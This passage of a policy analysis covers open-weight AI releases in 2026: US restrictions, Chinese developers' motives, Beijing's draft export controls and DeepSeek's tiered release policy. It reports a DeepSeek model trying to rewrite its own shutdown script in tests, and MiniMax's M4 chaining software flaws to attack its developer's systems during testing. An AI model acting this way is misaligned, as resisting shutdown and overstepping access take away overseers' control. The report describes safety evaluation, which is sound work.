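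### Safeguards that come too late

The main objection to all these incentives is that developers can't impose new safeguards on copies of a model once they have published its weights. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, attackers could have kept using their copies without the filter the company added in June.

Tests before release can't fully make up for this. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Anthropic admitted in February that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately well-funded state weapons programme. Unlike the host of a closed model, a developer that has published its weights can't respond if such a doubt turns out to be justified. Still, even Mark MacCarthy, who opposes exempting open weights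 from safety duties, conceded in Tech Policy Press that some of the most disturbing incidents so far had involved closed models.

Thinking Machines has given the most detailed reply of any publisher. It assumed that users would remove Inkling's safeguards, so it trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. In its tests, these versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models did. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release and found no meaningful increase in risk. The company concluded that withholding the weights would have protected nobody, because people could already download models at least as dangerous.

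This reasoning is sound for a single model that trails the others. It is less reassuring as a general rule, because each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Even if each release adds only a little danger, the total can become large.

Thinking Machines also proposes removing dangerous material from the training data, so that attackers have less to recover. Early experiments suggest that this can reduce a model's knowledge of biological and chemical weapons without making it worse at other things. The method looks less promising for hacking, the ability that led to the 2026 restrictions, because a model that is good at repairing software is likely to be good at finding flaws in it.

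For stronger models, the company would widen access in stages, starting with defenders, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. It accepts that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were already at the frontier when the government restricted them, so their developers could not have used the argument that justified releasing Inkling.

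## What Chinese developers and the Chinese government have done

Chinese developers kept publishing the weights of very large models in 2026, both while American models were off the market and after they returned. Some also kept strong models closed, and by December several had set stricter conditions for future releases. China's government praised openness in July, then proposed export controls on AI technology in October. If Chinese developers publish mainly to undercut American sellers, the restrictions should have come when American models were hardest to buy.

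### Why Chinese developers publish

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes a November 2025 interview in which Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, explained why the company releases open weights. Z.ai's flagship model was closed in 2024. After DeepSeek published R1, Li said, Z.ai's leaders saw that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from API access. Li added that releasing weights was the only way into the American market for a Chinese company, because "people just don't accept your API". Taking American models off sale would leave foreign buyers with fewer alternatives, but it wouldn't give them a reason to trust a Chinese host.

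The reason Chinese developers mention most is a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. The best Chinese models trail by months in tests, so Liang's estimate probably describes the hardware better than the models. Four American technology companies spent $350 billion or more in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts together invested less than $40 billion.

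Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers, who can tune their hardware to a popular model without asking its developer. Liang said it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, so the chipmakers need the help. They and the government benefit more directly than DeepSeek, which would gain later from having better chips to buy.

Reputation and cloud sales matter too. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the attention DeepSeek received showed other startups how openness could attract investors and staff, and that Qwen users may bring more business to Chinese cloud companies. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, argued in October that open source was Europe's best opportunity in AI. Peng (2026) observes in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that Alibaba would like Europeans to choose Qwen.

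Open weights let Chinese government offices, banks and the armed forces run models offline and adapt them to secret data. Beijing also offers open models to poorer countries as a public good. In July, 29 countries signed up as founders of a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too. Zhang and a co-author also point out that American export rules don't cover published weights, so Washington finds it hard to block the spread of Chinese open models.

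State encouragement alone doesn't determine whether a company releases its model weights. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed, although it faces the same government and chip shortage as Moonshot.

### The pressure to earn money

Alibaba shows that a profit motive can lead a company to keep a model closed even while American competition is strong. It has released the weights of most Qwen models but sells Qwen 3 Max only through an API. In January 2026, Chinese media described a dispute between Alibaba's technical staff, who wanted to release all weights, and managers, who cared more about API revenue. Cheung and Wang think the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, Zhou Jingren. All this happened about five months before the US government restricted any American model.

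Other developers have more investors to satisfy than they used to. In October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with backing from Tencent, and CNBC's sources thought the total might reach $15 billion. Z.ai and MiniMax are already publicly listed, and Moonshot was working towards a listing in July. Z.ai lost 35 per cent of its value in two days when Moonshot unveiled a better model. Shareholders who saw that have good reason to ask how much money developers make from releasing weights for free.

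Still, investors don't always want revenue first. DeepSeek attracted one of the largest private investments in any AI company after giving away its best-known models for nearly two years, which suggests its backers valued the users and reputation it had gained. The pressure to charge should grow as these companies mature, but the fundraising so far is weak evidence that they are about to stop releasing open weights.

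### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best example of what a company gains by publishing a model's weights when it can't serve its own customers. Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July, and within a day it had overtaken Fable 5 on a well-known web development leaderboard. Moonshot paused new subscriptions around 20 July because it lacked capacity, then uploaded the full weights on 27 July.

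A developer loses much less revenue by publishing its weights when it is short of machines. Suppose 30,000 people want to pay $20 a month for a model, but the developer has enough machines for only 10,000. With closed weights, it earns $200,000 a month. If it publishes and competition from other hosts pushes the price down to $16, it still fills its machines and earns $160,000, a fifth less. A developer with machines for all 30,000 would earn $600,000 with closed weights, and would lose nearly three-quarters of that if publishing left it with only 10,000 customers at $16.

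The developer in this example could instead raise its price until only 10,000 people wanted to subscribe. That would make the closed model more valuable, so the developer would lose more by publishing it. But the higher price would also drive away the programmers whose habits and tools a newcomer most wants to influence. Once Moonshot published K3, other hosts could serve such users, but Moonshot doesn't automatically get a share of what they pay. Publishing therefore helped Moonshot reach users more than it helped it earn revenue.

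K3's release is weaker evidence of the effect of American restrictions. When Moonshot released the weights, Fable 5 had been back on sale for nearly four weeks and GPT-5.6 had been on general sale for 18 days. Moonshot was therefore publishing against strong American competition, which fits the claim about undercutting. It was also short of chips, which alone would have been a sufficient reason to publish. If the American models had still been unavailable, more customers would have come to Moonshot, and it would have had to turn more of them away. A long American ban could therefore give a Chinese developer more reason to publish for as long as it is short of chips.

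In November Moonshot released the full weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, calls it the largest open model in the world, praises the release and argues that companies can still make money from open models. Moonshot kept publishing its largest models despite K3's success, shareholders' hopes and, by then, a government proposal to control some AI exports.

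### The July talks and Xi Jinping's speech

On 7 July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had spent the previous month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part, according to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Two of Reuters' three sources said the discussions covered both closed and more open models. One said officials had also discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who could fund AI startups. The limits might apply only to future models, and Reuters' sources didn't know whether the government would adopt them.

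The timing makes it tempting to see the talks as a copy of the American order of 12 June, but Chinese officials and lawyers had started down this road earlier. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders. In May, at a meeting held by a court that handles intellectual property, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three levels of control:

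- Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file a notice.
- Advanced technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Developers would generally not publish technology central to national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

Washington's example may have made such controls easier to defend. Reuters' sources said the officials were influenced by an American model, Mythos, which they feared could find flaws in Chinese software and might be used by Washington against China. This security motive is indirect, since keeping Chinese models at home doesn't protect Chinese software from Mythos. It would at least stop foreigners from using a Chinese equivalent against China.

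The profit motive explains the talks poorly, because companies trying to profit from the absence of American sellers would have asked for nearly the opposite of what officials discussed. Such companies would want as many foreign customers as possible, and a limit on foreign access to closed models would take those customers away. New rules on who may invest would also make it harder to raise money.

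Ten days after the report, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's president, Xi Jinping, called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster does not read this as a final decision in favour of open weights, as some observers did, because Xi's next point was the need for risk awareness, security and control. The phrase about open source also dates from a 2017 government plan, written before today's language models existed. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, predicts that the two aims will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier.

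Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents with downloaded models, since the state already watches the platforms on which anyone would have to organise. He thinks a growing danger from hacking is more likely to change their minds. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because few people have the hardware to run them at scale and the United States already has better ones. But an attacker doesn't need to own the hardware. Hosting companies began renting out GLM-5.2 within a day of its release, though a host can close an attacker's account.

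### The draft export controls of October

The government's proposal was milder than the July talks had suggested. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would bar companies from exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, or of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or central government work. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that the ministries would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.

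China's draft export controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology abroad, but not when foreigners use a model through an API, a website or an app, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Exporters of open-source technology would have a simpler licensing procedure, and anything already public would be exempt. The draft therefore treats hosted models and new weights very differently from American practice in 2026.

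| How a foreigner gets the model | United States in 2026 | China's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a hosted service | Commerce barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June | No control |
| Downloads weights that are already public | No control | No control |
| Downloads newly published weights | The August framework reportedly exempts American open models from review | The developer may first need a licence, under a simplified procedure, if the model contains restricted technology |

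Beijing has adopted Washington's general method, the export control, but the draft would apply it to the publication of weights, which Washington has not restricted. An American developer that wants to avoid government attention therefore has some reason to publish its weights, while a Chinese developer with the same aim would do better under the draft to keep its weights in China and sell access.

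The choice of banned technologies suggests that the controls are mainly about security. The ministries described the controls partly as a way to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure, and the items on malicious code fit that purpose. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministries called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any country. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) predicts that the controls will cover top-ranked models, which would most affect the companies that now publish the best weights.

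Some developers could also profit from such rules. A developer may want to charge for its best model but fear that a Chinese competitor will release the weights of an equivalent. A licence requirement for everyone would ease that fear, and the rules would not affect API sales. However, there is no public evidence that developers asked for the draft, and its simplified procedure for open-source exports suggests that the aim was not to stop competition from free models.

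The consultation closed on 15 November. The ministries are not known to have issued final rules by early December, though exporters already had to register some transfers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download while the draft was pending, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro soon afterwards. Beijing had therefore decided to keep a closer record of what leaves the country, but not yet to stop companies from publishing their strongest models.

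### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing

On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it manages serious risks. The company repeated that it would keep releasing open weights, but it set conditions that become stricter as its models improve. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it will approve hosted access and the release of weights separately, so a model approved for DeepSeek's own service won't automatically be available for download.

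DeepSeek will test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. If it plans to publish a model's weights, it will test that model without the filters that run on its servers, because people who download the weights don't get those filters. About a week before the policy appeared, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters, and in 12 per cent with them.

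The company then compares the model with its competitors and puts it in one of three tiers for each danger. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains the tiers as follows:

| Tier | Ability in the area tested | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | A passed safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the frontier of closed models | Further analysis of the risk, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
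| L3 | At least equal to the frontier of closed models | Committee approval and a recorded safety margin between the remaining risk and DeepSeek's limit |

If the risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, publish a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and may invite outside experts. 刘 doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek records the safety margin for L3 models internally, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether it has applied the rule.

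Under the tiers, American restrictions could affect Chinese publication for reasons that have little to do with customers. ChinaTechNews describes the closed models in the comparison as those accessible through an API. Suppose a new DeepSeek model scores 60 on a hacking test, the best open-weight model scores 55 and the best closed model on sale scores 70. The new model is in L2. If the US government then takes that closed model off the market and the best one left scores 58, the DeepSeek model moves into L3 and becomes harder to publish. This assumes that DeepSeek stops counting the withdrawn model, which it might not do.

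A strong open release has the opposite effect. If Moonshot published a model that scored 62 while the American model was still on sale, DeepSeek's model would fall into L1 and no longer need the committee's approval. Under the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule, each powerful open model would similarly have loosened the control on closed ones. One developer's release can therefore encourage another's by easing regulation as well as through commercial competition.

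DeepSeek gives safety as its reason for adopting the policy now, and Concordia's result gives that some support. DeepSeek also seems to have learned from other organisations, though not mainly from Washington. Its policy refers to red lines that Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both described new safety measures in the weeks before. Having just raised billions of dollars, DeepSeek might also want a respectable reason to keep a future model closed. But it could keep a model closed without publishing a policy, as Alibaba did with Qwen 3 Max, and the policy doesn't stop it from charging for a model while also giving the weights away.

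### MiniMax's M4 and other delayed releases

Within days, other Chinese developers also showed signs of becoming more careful. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reported on 8 December that several leading companies, including MiniMax and DeepSeek, had introduced tiered or delayed releases. Ma doesn't say how long the delays will last. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had reportedly announced new restrictions against misuse.

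MiniMax gave the most specific reasons for restricting a model. It removed some abilities from the public version of its new model M4, which has 2.7 trillion weights, and plans to offer them only to a few approved research institutions in China. During testing, M4 broke published encryption methods that had no previously known breaks and combined software flaws to attack MiniMax's own systems. The company strengthened its defences as a result.

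Security is a convincing explanation for restricting the model, since few companies would want the public to download a model that had just attacked them. Safety alone is a weaker explanation for limiting access to Chinese institutions, because a careful laboratory in Singapore would be no more dangerous than one in Shanghai. That limit fits the government's wish to keep sensitive technology at home, and it resembles the American practice of giving early access to trusted partners. MiniMax may also earn something from the restricted version, but much less from a small group of research institutions than it could from paying customers worldwide.

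Ma was writing in Global Times, which has an interest in presenting Chinese companies as responsible. The expert Ma quotes, Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, called the change "not an abandonment of open sourcing" and described it as a higher bar for frontier systems. That fits what DeepSeek and MiniMax have announced, though if the bar rises with each model, the best ones could eventually all stay closed.

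### Whether weaker American competition explains the changes

The dates allow a rough test of the claim that Chinese developers close their models when American sellers are held back.

| Move towards closure | Date | Strongest American models on general sale |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba keeps Qwen 3 Max closed | By January 2026 | Available |
| Commerce ministry discusses limits on foreign access | June to early July | Fable 5 missing for 18 days, GPT-5.6 delayed by 13 |
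| Ministries publish draft export controls | 16 October | Available |
| DeepSeek publishes its risk policy | 3 December | Available, but Anthropic had just paused general releases of new ones |
| MiniMax restricts M4 | Reported on 8 December | As above |

Only the commerce ministry's talks coincided with a serious shortage of American models, and the officials who held them wanted foreigners to have less access. Anthropic announced its pause on 30 November, three days before DeepSeek published its policy. DeepSeek is very unlikely to have set up a committee and a system of tests in that time. During the June restrictions, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 as promised.

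Five events are too few to rule the explanation out. Companies also plan ahead, and a Chinese developer that expects Washington to delay future American models might prepare to charge for its own before any delay begins. But there is better evidence for the other causes, none of which depends on American models being off the market. Alibaba's managers wanted API revenue, officials were afraid of hacking, and MiniMax had seen its own model break into the company's systems.

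Chinese developers could close their models because the models have improved, as well as because American competition has weakened. In the hypothetical market, a foreign developer closes its model because buyers have nothing better. If Chinese models caught up with American ones without any US restriction, their developers would also find it easier to charge for them. The models would also become more dangerous to publish, and DeepSeek's own rules would move them into L3. If closures followed a long American ban, an observer would need to separate the effect of the ban from the effect of better Chinese models.

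### What other countries would lose

Governments outside the United States and China now rely on open weights for their own AI projects. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of an index of such projects, counts 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions. Fifty of them are language models, and the developers of 40 of those have disclosed how they built them. Nineteen started from an existing open-weight model, 17 started from scratch and four did both, so 23 of the 40 used another developer's open weights.

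Singapore's national AI programme, for example, built a model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen, which already supported 119 languages. A government that does this controls the copy it runs and avoids most of the cost of training, but it still depends on a foreign company for the next base model.

Some analysts think Chinese open-weight releases are meant to create dependence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) makes the same comparison with Huawei as former Commerce official Emily Weinstein. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that adopting Chinese open weights uncritically replaces one dependency with another. A European government can reduce the risk by using weights that several hosts offer and avoiding software that works only with one Chinese cloud, but it can't do much if a developer decides to stop publishing weights.

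American policy has made Chinese open weights more attractive without providing a good substitute. In June the State Department expanded Pax Silica, its effort to build a supply chain for AI and chips with allied countries. Axios reported that the US government was undermining this effort by improvising its decisions about access to advanced models and paying too little attention to how China spreads open models. In October Reflection AI unveiled an American open model to compete with the Chinese ones. This gives other countries another option, but American open weights still trailed the best Chinese ones in the ranking that the House committees used in November.

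The October draft showed these governments that the supply of Chinese models was uncertain too. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October paper by Vivek Chilukuri, calls the draft a sign of a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. Public responses have been limited so far, partly because the rules aren't final. Analysts at Trivium China, a research firm, had said in July that tighter controls on weights would be "a huge deal", since Chinese models had spread abroad because anyone could download and run them locally.

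The effect on other countries would depend on which restrictions China and the US combined. If China limited new weights as strictly as the draft might allow, and the US repeated its June order, foreigners could still rent the best Chinese models and download the American open ones, but they could no longer run a near-frontier model on their own machines. A hospital that used a Chinese service to summarise its records would have to send them to a company it might not trust.

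If Beijing adopted the broader limits that officials discussed in July, foreigners would also lose hosted access to the newest Chinese models. Many businesses would probably pay more, as Reuters noted. Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and American publishers such as Nvidia would gain customers, but they would first have to build models good enough to replace the Chinese ones.

Older weights would keep working, which is the main protection open models give a country in such a dispute. That protection weakens as newer models improve. If the best open weights are six months behind the frontier when the United States and China stop releasing new ones, a country that depends on them will be 18 months behind a year later. Singapore could keep using its version of Qwen indefinitely, but American and Chinese agencies could use much stronger models to search Singapore's software for flaws.
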